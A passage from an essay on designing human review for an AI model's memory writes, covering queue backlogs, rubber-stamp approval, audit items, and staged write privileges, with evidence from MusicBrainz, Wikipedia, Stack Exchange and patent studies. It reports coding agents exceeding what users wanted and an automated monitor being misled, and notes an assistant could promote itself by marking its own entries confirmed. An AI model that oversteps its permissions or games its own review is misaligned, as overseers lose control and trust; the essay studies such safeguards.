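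A new fact can also conflict with records it doesn't replace. If the user really has moved to Bristol, entries about her Leeds gym and her commute may be wrong as well. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for finding such conflicts. It highlights stored entries that might conflict with a new statement, using red for direct conflicts and pink for ambiguous ones, and explains each conflict. In one example, an investment assistant's memory describes a student who admires Warren Buffett. When the student buys cryptocurrency, the tool flags the entry about Buffett, who has strongly criticized cryptocurrencies.

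Twelve people tried this interface and ChatGPT's Canvas, a document editor with a chat window. With each tool, they had to fit three new pieces of information into a list of 30 entries, either a game design or the student's financial memory. Six always checked for conflicts before letting the tool change anything, though they could have skipped this step. Five others had it make the changes first and then reviewed them. Participants made an average of 4 individual edits with the new interface and 0.65 with Canvas, and nine said the new interface gave them more control.

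They also took 38% longer. Vaithilingam and colleagues report that the extra control came without extra workload. The participants' workload ratings didn't differ significantly, but a study of 12 people could have missed a real difference. The participants were also paid to review somebody else's records for a few minutes, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would review their own every week.

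More worryingly, some participants didn't check entries that the tools hadn't flagged. Canvas failed to find any conflict in 18 cases, and in nine of them the participant accepted the result without looking further. With the new interface, five participants skipped parts of the list that had no highlighting. Highlighting some entries therefore, in effect, steers people away from the rest. In the pilot studies, users had called a missed conflict catastrophic and a false alarm easy to skim past, so the researchers tuned the tool to flag too much. That works for an occasional update to a list of 30 entries, but in a weekly queue, false alarms take up reviews that the user could have used for something else.

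### Sixteen in, ten out

Suppose the user reviews ten entries a week, which takes five minutes at half a minute each. If 16 arrive each week, the queue grows by six a week and reaches 78 after 13 weeks. If she reads the oldest first, an entry that joins the queue then will wait nearly eight weeks. That is about four times the 13 days that made Russian Wikipedia's queue seem slow, and the wait for new entries gets longer every week.

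She could clear the backlog in 39 minutes if she were willing to read 78 notes about herself in one sitting. More likely, she will approve them all or stop opening the list. If she read the newest notes first, she would review some while they were still current, but six a week would never be reviewed.

A deadline stops the queue from growing. If every entry leaves the queue after a week, she still reads ten, and the other six (37.5%) leave unread. Depending on its default, the system either discards those six or saves them without review. Over 13 weeks, that again adds up to 78 unread entries.

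Automation Anywhere sets such a deadline. If no administrator acts within seven days of the agent detecting a memory, the system rejects it automatically. The company's guide to managing memories describes expired items as "automatically removed", while items that an administrator rejects go into an archive. The agent uses neither. In one of the company's own examples, a user writes "I prefer to receive code examples in Python rather than pseudocode." If the administrator is on holiday that week, the agent loses a preference that the user stated outright and that needed no review.

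Seeq allows at most 20 pending memories, or fewer if they are long. A queue growing by six a week would pass 20 in its fourth week. Even memories the user asks for start as pending, so they count toward the limit.

It would be better to slow the writer down. MusicBrainz's *Code of Conduct for Bots* bars automated editors from having more than 2,500 edits open at once and asks them to make no more than 1,000 a day, so that people who want to check every edit can. An assistant whose user reviews ten entries a week could likewise propose no more than ten a week, and would have to choose the ones that matter. Saving harmless inferences provisionally, as suggested earlier, would greatly reduce the number of entries to review. If six of the 12 inferences were about things like taste in music, only ten writes would need review.

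If an average of ten entries arrive each week and the reviewer reads at most ten, a backlog can still build up. In a week with six entries she reads six, and her four unused reviews don't carry over to a week with 14. The average intake has to stay below the number she will read.

MusicBrainz's *Voting suggestions* offers volunteers ready-made searches, including one for removals and merges, which are the hardest edits to undo. A memory queue should also put first the entries that could do the most harm before she next looks. Sorting strictly by age would use up her ten reviews on the earliest entries, whatever their risk.

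### How MusicBrainz came to accept silence

Over about two decades, MusicBrainz has moved steadily towards accepting unread contributions. Under the current rules, described in MusicBrainz's *Voting*, an edit that goes to a vote normally stays open for seven days, though three unanimous votes can accept or reject it sooner. At the deadline, it passes if it has more Yes votes than No votes or if nobody has voted No, so an edit with no votes is accepted.

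Most removals and merges stay open for at least 48 hours, even with three Yes votes. After a first No vote, the contributor has at least 72 hours to reply or withdraw the edit.

In MusicBrainz's early days, an edit with no votes by its deadline stayed open, and the next vote decided it, according to *History:Moderation Improvements*. Many edits in the queue added new releases, such as albums, and contributors estimated that about 90% of those were fine. They planned to accept new releases that drew no votes, mainly to shorten the queue.

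By 2007, MusicBrainz usually accepted edits that received no votes, but the outcome depended on the quality rating of the record. *History:Data Quality* describes a scheme in which unvoted edits passed after 14 days on ordinary records and after four days on poor ones, but failed on records marked as high quality. This is close to what a user's memory needs, since it protects confirmed entries while letting doubtful ones improve quickly. MusicBrainz later retired the "No votes received" status given to the failed edits. The status had probably affected few records, since 0.1% of releases were marked as high quality in May 2026.

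Some contributors wanted to return to an earlier system. MusicBrainz's *History:New Voting Proposal* would have left every edit open until it had three Yes votes. The first problem it listed was that the queue would grow, and by February 2008 the proposal had failed for lack of support.

MusicBrainz then took more and more edits out of the queue. *Server update, 2014-11-03* (MetaBrainz, 2014) announced that several more types of edit had become automatic and that contributors could tick a box to request a vote anyway. A year later the site did the same for new releases and for relationships, which link, say, a song to its composer. Freso reported in *Google Code-in announcement!* (2015) that open edits dropped significantly within weeks. The developers had calculated that contributors cancelled or voted down only 0.78% of the edits that added relationships.

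That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts objections and an edit that nobody reads can't draw one. When a volunteer counted the open edits in June 2007, only 25% of those adding relationships had a Yes or No vote. The developers' better argument was that these edits are easy to remove. For new releases, they argued that other software could already be using a release's permanent identifier while the vote was still open, so holding the edit had never really kept the release out.

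Users complained that new releases had become harder to check because automatic edits didn't appear in the lists they used for reviewing. The developers promised to include a week's worth of automatic edits in those lists, and said they hoped to let people hide the ones they had dealt with. An assistant that saves entries before the user reviews them needs a similar list of recent entries the user hasn't yet looked at.

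### How many edits get a vote

The June 2007 count, MusicBrainz's *History:Change Default Data Quality Proposal/Raw Numbers* (2007), covers 11,836 open edits, of which 2,339 (19.8%) had at least one Yes or No vote. The final share was probably higher, because some of the others would have received a vote before their deadline. Volunteers paid more attention to some of the riskier edits, and had voted on 16 of 28 release mergers but none of 91 track number changes. However, they had voted on only 4 of 29 release removals, which were just as risky as mergers.

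Recent figures are lower, mainly because most edits no longer need a vote. MusicBrainz's *Database statistics* (2026) lists 379,990 edits and 17,696 votes for one week of May 2026. Even if every vote had gone to a different edit, fewer than 5% of edits would have received one. It is fairer to compare the votes with the 48,462 edits that were open at the time. Most edits stay open for a week at most, so at least about that many must be opened to voting each week, and no more than about 37% of them can receive a vote. Of the 3,418 people who took part that week, 3,382 edited and 176 voted.

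People may read an edit without voting on it. In the forum thread *Is Musicbrainz currently in more of a "development" state, rather than "maintenance"?*, one contributor describes looking over many edits to favourite artists and voting mostly to object. On a site with thousands of active contributors, a lack of votes is therefore weak evidence that an edit is all right. For an edit to a user's own memory, it is hardly evidence at all, because the user is the only reviewer and may not have opened the list.

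### What to do with unread entries

The system can also use the values from the insomnia example to decide whether to save or discard an entry that reaches its deadline unread. Saving it has the same expected loss as before, p·H. Discarding it has an expected loss of (1 − p)·B, the chance that the entry is right times its benefit if it is. For "User has insomnia", the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes from saving and 0.8 × 5 = 4 minutes from discarding, so the system should discard it.

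With the same chance of error and the same value, saving an unreviewed inference and discarding it lose equal time on average when an error would waste 20 minutes. Review was worthwhile when an error would waste more than about 4.4 minutes. An inference that could waste ten minutes if wrong, such as that she prefers evening appointments, is therefore worth showing to her, but if she never looks at it, saving it is better than discarding it. Always saving or always discarding unreviewed inferences will be the wrong choice for some of them.

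| Held write | If nobody reads it in time |
|---|---|
| Inferred preference that could do little harm | Save provisionally, and let it lapse without new evidence |
| Inferred health or belief | Discard |
| Imported content | Discard, and look up the source again if needed |
| Change to a confirmed record, based on an inference | Keep the old record |
| Deletion on the assistant's initiative | Keep the record |
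| Anything the user stated or asked for | Carry it out |

The last row should rarely apply, because these writes shouldn't be in the queue. It matters for products like Seeq's and Automation Anywhere's, which hold them for review anyway.

Keeping the old record is the least comfortable of these defaults, because the user may have moved to Bristol. But a question about rents is weak evidence against a record she confirmed, and the assistant can ask where she lives the next time it matters. Similarly, if she asks for a training plan while the insomnia entry is pending, the assistant can ask about her sleep then, when the answer would help her.

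Whether the system saves or discards unreviewed entries by default, it should record that nobody read them. Automation Anywhere gives expired memories the same status as those an administrator has rejected. If a developer later used the rejections to teach the agent what not to propose, it would learn not to propose memories such as a user's preference for Python, even if they had only expired. Entries saved by default should also be labeled as unreviewed, or the assistant may treat them as confirmed by the user.

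*History:Change Default Data Quality Proposal* (BrianFreud, 2007) suggested such a label for MusicBrainz. A release added without a vote would be marked "Unverified", and a verified release would lose that status after a set number of unvoted edits, perhaps five. The label avoided the words "low quality" because some contributors took offence at seeing their work described that way. Others worried that a growing share of the database would be unverified. BrianFreud answered that it already was, and that the site just didn't show it.

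### Entries that go out of date while they wait

A record can change while a proposed edit to it is waiting for review. Suppose that on Monday the assistant proposes replacing Leeds with Bristol as the user's home city. On Wednesday the user says she has moved to Bath, and the assistant saves that at once. If she approves Monday's proposal on Thursday without thinking, she could overwrite Bath with Bristol.

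Hermes prevents this by tying each approval to the exact entry the change was written for. If that entry has changed since, Hermes refuses the write even though she approved it. The refused write stays on the list until she rejects it, which is more of a nuisance in a queue of 78 than in a short one. MusicBrainz closes such edits itself. According to MusicBrainz's *Edits*, an edit fails if another edit has already changed the data or if the item no longer exists. The site's statistics list about 204,000 failures of these two types, compared with some 322,000 edits that were voted down, so out-of-date proposals are a routine problem for a queue.

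Hermes's check compares a proposal with the memory, so it can't detect when a proposal has gone out of date. "User is flying to Lisbon on Friday" is out of date by the following Monday, even if neither the proposal nor any stored entry has changed. Proposals about events should leave the queue when the event is over, however few days they have waited, while a fact about where the user works can wait longer.

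Delay also makes entries harder to review accurately. After nearly eight weeks in the queue, even the careful version of the insomnia entry, "User was up late twice this week", is false unless the software has replaced "this week" with a date. The reviewer may also no longer remember whether the deadline or the cricket was the reason for the late nights.

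## Preventing approval without reading

Ten entries a week take about five minutes to read, but the user may approve all ten without looking at them. People do this for at least four reasons. After enough similar requests, pressing the button becomes a habit. Some systems reward reviewers for the number of items they handle, so reading carefully reduces their reward. A long backlog pressures reviewers to hurry. And if nearly every item is fine, approving an item unread usually gives the right result.

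The remedy depends on the cause. Asking for approval less often might break a habit, but it won't stop someone who is collecting points. The causes also tend to occur together, so evidence that seems to be about one is often partly about another.

### One dangerous command per session

The clearest evidence on repetition comes from coding agents, which may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work with the company's agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

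Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which a model judges each command before it runs, blocked it in 937 of the same 1,053 cases (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The drop fits a habit of approving without reading, but repetition within the session can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because people missed about 83% of the commands even at the start. They may have brought the habit from their own work, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who click through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

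Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in manual approval looking bad, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The company also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The people who chose each mode may have differed in other ways.

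The testers would have added very little as a second check. They caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A user reviewing her own memory could add more, because she knows things that no automated check can find in the conversation, such as that she was up late for the cricket. There is also more left for her to catch, since the model checkers that Liu and Zhao tested on memories had catch rates far below 89%.

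The automated check should be compared with hurried approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. Anthropic says the check is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

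### When nearly everything is fine

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. If 97% of them were safe, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97%, so the approval rate alone can't show whether people read the requests.

The experiment has a similar problem. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has repeated the same action, but has also learned that the commands are harmless. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to keep the number of requests the same and vary the share of dangerous ones. Anthropic didn't do that, so the idea that safe items cause rubber-stamping is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

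An operator can still act on it with little effort. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, about 23% of inferences were wrong or unwelcome, so a queue of ten inferences would contain about two that the user should reject, which gives her a good reason to read it. If the operator also held all 24 of the week's stated facts with the 12 inferences, and 2% of the facts were wrong, the share worth rejecting would fall to about 9%. After seeing mostly safe items, she may decide that reading the queue is pointless.

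People who get too many requests also find ways to stop them. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. A user who tires of approving notes about her taste in music might switch off approval for all notes, including those about her health.

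### Asking less often, about larger things

The same users who approve 97% of commands reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently capable of disagreeing with it. Plans come up less often than commands and describe in ordinary language what the agent is about to do. Users also know what they wanted, so they can judge a plan better than a line of shell code.

The contrast doesn't prove that people review plans well. People often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and plans may be wrong more often than commands. Nobody planted bad plans to see how many people would approve. Still, the contrast is a good reason to try asking for approval rarely, and about something the user has an opinion on.

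For memory, the closest equivalent to a plan is a conclusion plus what the assistant would do about it. The assistant could ask, "You were up late twice this week. Do you usually sleep badly, and should I keep your training light?" That question covers the insomnia entry and anything the assistant might later base on it, such as "User should avoid evening exercise". It also shows the user why her answer matters, which a three-word note in a list doesn't.

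Putting ten unrelated entries behind a single button wouldn't have the same effect, because she would still have ten requests to consider. Even in a question about one subject, each claim needs its own answer. Otherwise, she might accept a claim that she has insomnia because she remembers the late nights.

A wrong memory also differs from a dangerous command in ways that make 13.6% a poor forecast. The user needs no technical knowledge to judge "User has insomnia", so she may do better than the testers. But she may do worse because the memory looks harmless, so she has less reason to slow down than someone who sees a command to delete a company's database and understands it. The command also does its damage at once, while a false memory may do nothing for weeks and then affect many answers, unless she finds and deletes it first.

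With the values used earlier for the insomnia entry, review is worthwhile if the user catches more than 7% of errors. The testers' catch rate would have been above 7% early in a session and below it after 50 requests. An operator therefore needs to know the catch rate in its own queue.

### Badges and audits on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange gave volunteers badges for completing reviews, and some responded by approving everything. According to an April 2014 account from someone close to the site's moderation, reviewers approved spam in the month or so after the badges arrived and before the site introduced tests, and some of that spam received upvotes. People were still finding it when the account appeared.

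The software tests reviewers with audit items. For questions and answers, it shows an old post with a known outcome, such as a deleted piece of spam or an answer with many upvotes and no downvotes. It hides the score and disguises the author so the post looks new. For suggested edits, it creates a made-up edit by inserting random words that look useful at a glance but make no sense. A reviewer who passes gets a thank-you, and one who fails gets a warning.

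Several failures close together lead to a ban from reviewing. At first each automatic ban lasted two days, so a determined badge collector could wait for it to end. In early 2013 one reviewer received five of these bans in under four weeks, and then a 30-day ban from a moderator. By mid-July the reviewer had received four more. Later that month Stack Exchange's developers introduced longer bans for repeat offenders: two days for the first ban within a 30-day window, seven for the second and 30 for the third. Because the third ban lasts as long as the window, the next one is two days again.

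The 2014 account of the results is very positive. According to it, people who had approved everything came back from a ban as good reviewers, and all but a handful of those who tried to game the system either stopped or reformed.

This evidence is testimony from staff and others close to the system, without figures. Mass approval began soon after Stack Exchange introduced the badges, which suggests that rewards for volume cause rubber-stamping. But Stack Exchange kept the badges when it added the audits, so its experience doesn't show what removing the badges would have done. It also doesn't show whether reviewers improved, left, or only got better at recognising tests.

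Reviewers complained about the audits for years, mostly because the expected response was sometimes wrong. The software chose it automatically, so an off-topic question with many upvotes could be used as an example of a good one. One reviewer failed for opening the dialog for closing a question, even though they just wanted to see other people's reasons. Another noticed that an answer had already been deleted, chose "no action needed", and failed. Several asked for a button to disagree with the verdict, and one stopped reviewing because they found the messages insulting.

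A staff member replied that the site ran many hundreds of audits a day and that the people who complained about them were not a typical sample. That is fair, but a faulty audit does the most harm to careful reviewers. Someone who approves everything will pass any audit that presents a post as good, while someone who reads the post closely and rejects it as off-topic will get a warning.

An assistant shouldn't give the user streaks, progress bars or congratulations for emptying the memory queue. A company that has administrators review memories should be equally wary of judging those administrators by the queue's length. One Stack Exchange reviewer also reported that earning a badge left little reason to keep reviewing.

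### Whether a backlog makes reviewers careless

People who work on long queues often say that the length makes them careless. In *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), a Wikipedia user describes volunteers who watch hundreds or thousands of pages and check them superficially, if only for lack of capacity. The Signpost (2018) reports that by 2007 the checking of new articles on English Wikipedia was "hit and miss" while the backlog grew out of control. Both sources are testimony, and the second shows only that inconsistent checking and a growing backlog occurred together.

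Wikify's *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC* covers 1,009 Wikipedia draft submissions from late 2025, excluding drafts so poor that they failed a quick first check. Reviewers declined 68% and approved 27%. The 11 busiest reviewers handled about 40% of the sample and approved 23% of those drafts, slightly less than average, so the figures don't show busy reviewers approving drafts with little scrutiny. The agency behind Wikify works with brands that want Wikipedia articles and may have an interest in blaming reviewers, but that would hardly lead it to report so many approvals.

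A low approval rate doesn't prove that the reviewers read carefully, though. Accepting a bad draft can bring public criticism, so a reviewer in a hurry will tend to decline. Wikify gives the example of an article on Manon Bannerman, of the pop group Katseye, which reviewers repeatedly declined although it cited many profiles of her. They approved an article on a Georgian businessman that cited three sources and no media coverage. The study didn't compare periods with long and short queues, so it can't show whether the backlog affected such decisions.

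Wikipedia's backlog drives, in which volunteers try to clear a queue within a month, come closer to a test. In July 2021, volunteers cleared more than 4,000 waiting drafts, according to Wikipedia's *WikiProject Articles for creation/July 2021 Backlog Drive* (2021). The busiest reviewer made 1,137 decisions, or nearly 37 a day. The top three reviewers together accepted about 16% of the drafts they decided on. Participants earned points for reviews, so the drive combined a backlog with a reward for volume.

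As a safeguard, it also gave participants points for re-reviewing each other's decisions, which they did 1,266 times. The scores list 54 reviews as "failed", about 4% of that number. This is mildly reassuring, but the page doesn't define a failure, and the re-reviewers were also collecting points. A re-review can be as careless as a review, a problem that audit items avoid.

*New pages patrol/Backlog drives/January 2024* (2024) describes a later Wikipedia drive to review new articles, which gave one point for each review and one for each re-review. Awarding equal points at least removes the penalty for checking another reviewer's work. The organisers also asked participants to raise any mistakes with the original reviewer, which is more feedback than most review systems provide.

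Samwalton9-WMF (2025) found in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process* that the share of drafts accepted rose from about 16% to about 31% during the November 2023 drive. Hurried approval could explain the rise. Reviewers instead said that volunteers are keener to take on long or complicated drafts during a drive, so good drafts that nobody had wanted to judge finally get a decision. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

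A backlog can also grow because people leave items unreviewed, even if nobody approves them carelessly. Korean Wikipedia began using a translation tool based on a language model, which increased the number of articles but not the number of reviewers. One editor interviewed for *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reported 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. The volunteers responded by tracking the tool's articles separately and forming a team to work through them.

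### Less time for each decision

The best causal evidence comes from the US Patent Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners over their careers, using records of more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the time an examiner gets per application by roughly 10% to 15%. For artificial intelligence applications, the time allotted falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade they studied to 23.4 hours at the highest.

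Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a team, so a promotion doesn't bring an examiner better inventions. Examiners with the same years of service could be at different grades, so Frakes and Wasserman could also separate the effect of less time from that of experience. As the time per application fell by about half, the share granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work.

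The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Inventors granted US patents after these promotions were less likely to get patents for the same inventions from the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application.

Hurried patent examiners lean towards approval because American law presumes that an application should be granted. An examiner has to explain a refusal but can approve with almost no explanation. Wikipedia's draft reviewers have the opposite incentive. In a memory queue, the operator decides which answer is easier. If approving takes one tap and rejecting opens a form, a user in a hurry will approve, so both should take one tap.

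This is strong evidence that people scrutinize each item less when they have less time for it. But these examiners had less time because of a rule about their pay grade, and a backlog may or may not reduce the time people spend on each item.

In the United States, a patent applicant can respond to a refusal by filing again, which puts another application in the queue. Approving the first application avoids this. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) report in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* that when the backlog began to grow quickly in the mid-1990s, grant rates rose more in the technologies where applicants most often file again.

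Memory queues could also easily wear users down into approving entries they have read and rejected. If the assistant proposes "User has insomnia" again every time the user rejects it, she will eventually approve it to be left alone. The software should record her rejections and not propose the same entry again without new evidence.

A study of US appeals courts looked at something closer to an ordinary backlog. From 2002, a surge of cases from one federal agency raised the caseloads of two of these courts by more than 40%, while the other circuits saw little change. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) examined civil appeals and found that the two affected courts began to overrule lower courts less often. Because civil appeals were unrelated to the surge, a change in the quality of the agency's cases couldn't explain the result.

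According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, Shay Lavie interpreted the same events differently, finding fewer reversals in one of the two courts but crediting the other with adapting its procedures. Fewer reversals also don't necessarily mean worse decisions, since judges with spare time may overturn rulings that were good enough.

There is good evidence that people scrutinise less when they have less time, and some evidence that a flood of cases has the same effect. The evidence that a backlog by itself causes people to approve without reading is weak. The Wikipedia figures either don't show it or have another explanation, and the patent and court studies involve professionals who have to decide every case. A user with 78 entries waiting is free to ignore them, and is at least as likely to do that as to approve them unread. On MusicBrainz, where silence counts as acceptance, ignoring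 entries can have the same result as approving them. Keeping the queue short is sensible whether users ignore entries or approve them unread.

### Measuring a reviewer

To find out whether reviewers are reading, an operator has to test them with audit items. Suppose a user sees 20 false entries over several months and rejects three. Her measured catch rate is 15%, but luck has a large effect with so few items. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in at least 95% of such tests, runs from about 3% to 38%. That range includes 7%, the catch rate at which reviewing the insomnia entry breaks even, so the operator can't tell from this test whether her review is worth her time.

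| Audit items caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 143 of 1,053 (Anthropic's testers) | 13.6% | 12% to 16% |

Twenty audit items are enough to tell a very good reviewer from a very bad one, but not to rank two mediocre ones. A hundred would give a much better estimate, but at one a week they would take almost two years, and by then the user's habits may have changed.

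Measuring the review screen is more practical than measuring each user. If 1,000 consenting users each see one audit item, the operator gets an estimate about as precise as Anthropic's without showing anyone a second item. The operator can then compare two versions of the screen, such as one that shows the user's own words and one that doesn't, or check whether the catch rate falls when the weekly queue grows from 10 entries to 20. The average won't show which users are reading, but most design decisions don't depend on that.

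The audits also need true entries. A user who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, and her assistant never learns anything about her. Stack Exchange mixes good posts with bad ones for this reason. The operator should report both the share of false entries that users reject and the share of true entries that they approve.

Other signs are easier to collect but less reliable. If a user approves ten entries in six seconds, she has not read them. A slower pace is only weak evidence that she read them, since she may have been doing something else. If she approves an entry and deletes it a month later, she may have missed an error the first time, or the fact may have changed. She will also never notice many of the errors she approves.

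### False statements in a user's own queue

Stack Exchange's reviewers judge strangers' posts, but a memory audit shows the user a false statement about herself, in a list that is supposed to describe her. "User has diabetes" could frighten someone who is waiting for test results. "User is looking for a divorce lawyer" might convince her that someone else has been using her account. Even a harmless false entry could make her trust the assistant less, and a user who expects tricks may start rejecting true entries.

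The operator also has to know that the statement is false. If it makes up "User plays the violin", users who do play the violin will approve the entry and fail the test. Stack Exchange's faulty audits have the same problem, and here the user knows better than the operator whether the statement is true.

A safer method is to take something the user has stated plainly and change one detail. If she wrote last week, "I don't own a car", the audit item could read "User owns a car", with her actual words shown beside it. Anyone who reads both will see the mistake. The operator should choose dull subjects and avoid health, money, relationships and anything else that might upset the user. Spotting a contradiction is easier than noticing that two late nights don't amount to insomnia, so the test will probably overestimate how many bad inferences she would catch. But someone who misses a plain contradiction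 almost certainly isn't reading.

Users should agree to the tests beforehand. The assistant could explain that an occasional entry will be a test, and then reveal each one as soon as the user answers it. Knowing about the tests will probably make people more careful, so the measured rate would apply only to users who know. That is acceptable if the operator keeps running the tests for as long as it relies on the rate. Anyone who objects should be able to opt out of the tests and still review entries.

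An approved audit item must never become a memory. In Anthropic's study, approving the dangerous command didn't run it, and a memory test needs the same guarantee. The software should keep audit items in a separate store and block them when saving entries, whatever the user answers. If the test replaced a real proposal, the software should return the correct version to the queue afterwards.

Even if the save is blocked, an assistant that rereads old conversations in the background could find "User owns a car, approved" in a log and save it. Audit items and their answers therefore have to stay out of the chat history, the model's prompts and any data used to train it. They also shouldn't count for or against the assistant, because it didn't write them.

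When a user fails an audit, the better response is to shorten her queue to only the most harmful entries and rely less on her approvals. She can't be banned from reviewing, as she would be on Stack Exchange, because the memory is hers and a ban would leave it with no reviewer. A company, by contrast, can stop a careless administrator from reviewing for a week and give the work to a colleague.

Suppose 20 of every 100 inferences are wrong, and the user catches 15% of the errors and approves everything else. She rejects three entries and approves 97, of which 17 are wrong. Her review lowers the share of errors only from 20% to 17.5%, whereas catching 80% of the errors would lower it to under 5%. Labeling the 97 entries "confirmed by the user" would therefore make them seem more reliable than they are. An operator who looked only at her approval rate would think the assistant was right 97% of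 the time, and might decide that it no longer needed review.

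## Granting and widening write privileges

Operators can't keep every inference under review forever. They need a way to let the assistant save more without review as evidence of its accuracy builds up, starting with the writes that can do the least harm. If the assistant is almost always right about which films a user enjoys, asking her to confirm each one wastes her time and makes her less likely to read a more important entry, such as one about insomnia.

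| Step | What the assistant may do without review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose only | "User doesn't own a car" waits for approval |
| 2 | Save stated facts | Leeds becomes Bristol after "I've moved" |
| 3 | Save low-risk inferences provisionally | "User likes Nirvana", which lapses without new evidence |
| 4 | Save low-risk inferences outright | The same entry, with no expiry date |
| 5 | Change or delete existing records on its own initiative | Removing a planned trip once the date has passed |

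The first step suits a trial before release better than a user's first weeks, because holding a record of her sesame allergy for approval could do more harm than saving it. A wrong provisional entry in step 3 disappears by itself, while a wrong entry saved outright in step 4 stays until somebody notices it. Changes and deletions come last because they can destroy a correct record, but a change she requests herself counts as a stated fact and belongs to step 2.

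### A separate privilege for each kind of write

An assistant shouldn't advance through all five steps on the basis of a single score. Suppose it proposes 24 stated facts and 12 inferences each week, and 2% of the facts and 20% of the inferences are wrong. Its overall error rate is 8%, which is four times the rate for facts and less than half the rate for inferences. Recording "I don't own a car" takes accurate copying, while concluding that someone has insomnia takes judgement, so a long record of accurate copying is weak evidence of good judgement.

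Shared knowledge bases also set permissions by the kind of change. MusicBrainz generally applies anyone's additions and minor corrections at once, and lets its trusted "auto-editors" make a wider range of changes without a vote. Auto-editors can also approve other people's edits immediately, but according to MusicBrainz's *Editor*, they can't do this for some destructive types of edit.

Operators can divide the kinds too finely. If they split the 12 weekly inferences evenly among music, food, work and travel, each subject gets three a week, and collecting the same amount of evidence about any one of them takes four times as long. It makes sense to group subjects where the assistant draws similar conclusions and mistakes do about the same amount of harm.

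Some kinds of write should stay closed to the assistant however good its record is:

- Inferences about health, beliefs and other sensitive matters, if the user hasn't opted in. Accuracy is no substitute for her consent, and some of the inferences that most bothered people in Monteiro and colleagues' study were correct.
- Recording imported content as something the user said or confirmed. The assistant's past conduct reveals nothing about the stranger who writes the next email, so the limit has to depend on the source.
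- Marking an entry as confirmed by the user, or changing the assistant's own permissions. Either would let the assistant produce the evidence for its next promotion.
- Removing or overwriting, without the user's word, a record she has confirmed or one that protects her safety, such as a nut allergy.

Wikipedia's bot policy contains similar exclusions for automated editors. Bots shouldn't assign categories to people, and a human must check the list of affected articles before a bot adds sensitive categories. Unsupervised bots also shouldn't make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. Operators can get an exception if they show that the bot will make no mistakes, or if the community agrees to let it run unsupervised, as it has for some bots that revert vandalism with an accepted rate of false alarms. Nearly everything an assistant infers about its user depends on context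 and describes a person, so even step 3 allows more than Wikipedia's policy normally would.

### How people earn trust on Wikipedia and MusicBrainz

German Wikipedia promotes contributors automatically. Tran and colleagues give the threshold as 300 edits and at least 30 comments explaining them. Wikipedia's page *Flagged revisions/Sighted versions* also lists requirements of 60 days and no blocks for the German edition. For the Polish edition, it lists 500 edits, 90 days and no blocks.

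These thresholds mostly measure activity. Someone who makes 300 mediocre edits gets the same rights as someone who makes 300 excellent ones, provided nobody blocks either of them. The thresholds do screen out the worst contributors, since a vandal would rarely make 300 edits before being blocked, but they don't identify the good ones.

German Wikipedia also had a lower level, at which an account's own edits appeared without review but its owner couldn't approve anyone else's. Dobusch (2013), in *Sighted versions in Wikipedia*, lists the requirements:

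- at least 30 days since registration, and no blocks ever
- at least 150 edits to articles, or 50 that a reviewer later approved
- at least seven edits spaced three or more days apart
- edits to at least eight different pages
- at least 20 edits with a summary

Edits from the last two days didn't count, which gave other people some time to object. The other conditions made it hard to qualify by making many edits in one afternoon. Another wiki's request for similar settings, on Wikimedia Phabricator, added the condition that others had reverted no more than 3% of a candidate's edits, which comes closer to measuring quality.

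On MusicBrainz, a new contributor may vote on other people's edits once the account is more than two weeks old, has a verified email address and has more than ten accepted edits. Only edits that went through voting count, so nobody can qualify with trivial changes that the site applies automatically. But because edits that draw no votes also pass, someone could reach the threshold with edits that no one else had read.

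To become an auto-editor, a contributor must be nominated by an existing auto-editor and win an election. Voters can consider things that a count misses, such as whether the candidate handles disagreement sensibly, but the process is slow. MusicBrainz's *Editor Rating*, a failed proposal, described it as still lengthy and suggested that editors earn privileges automatically instead. Newcomers could only add information, so a bad editor who opened a new account could do little damage. After perhaps 50 edits with 90% approval, newcomers would gain a vote, and later the right to change existing data.

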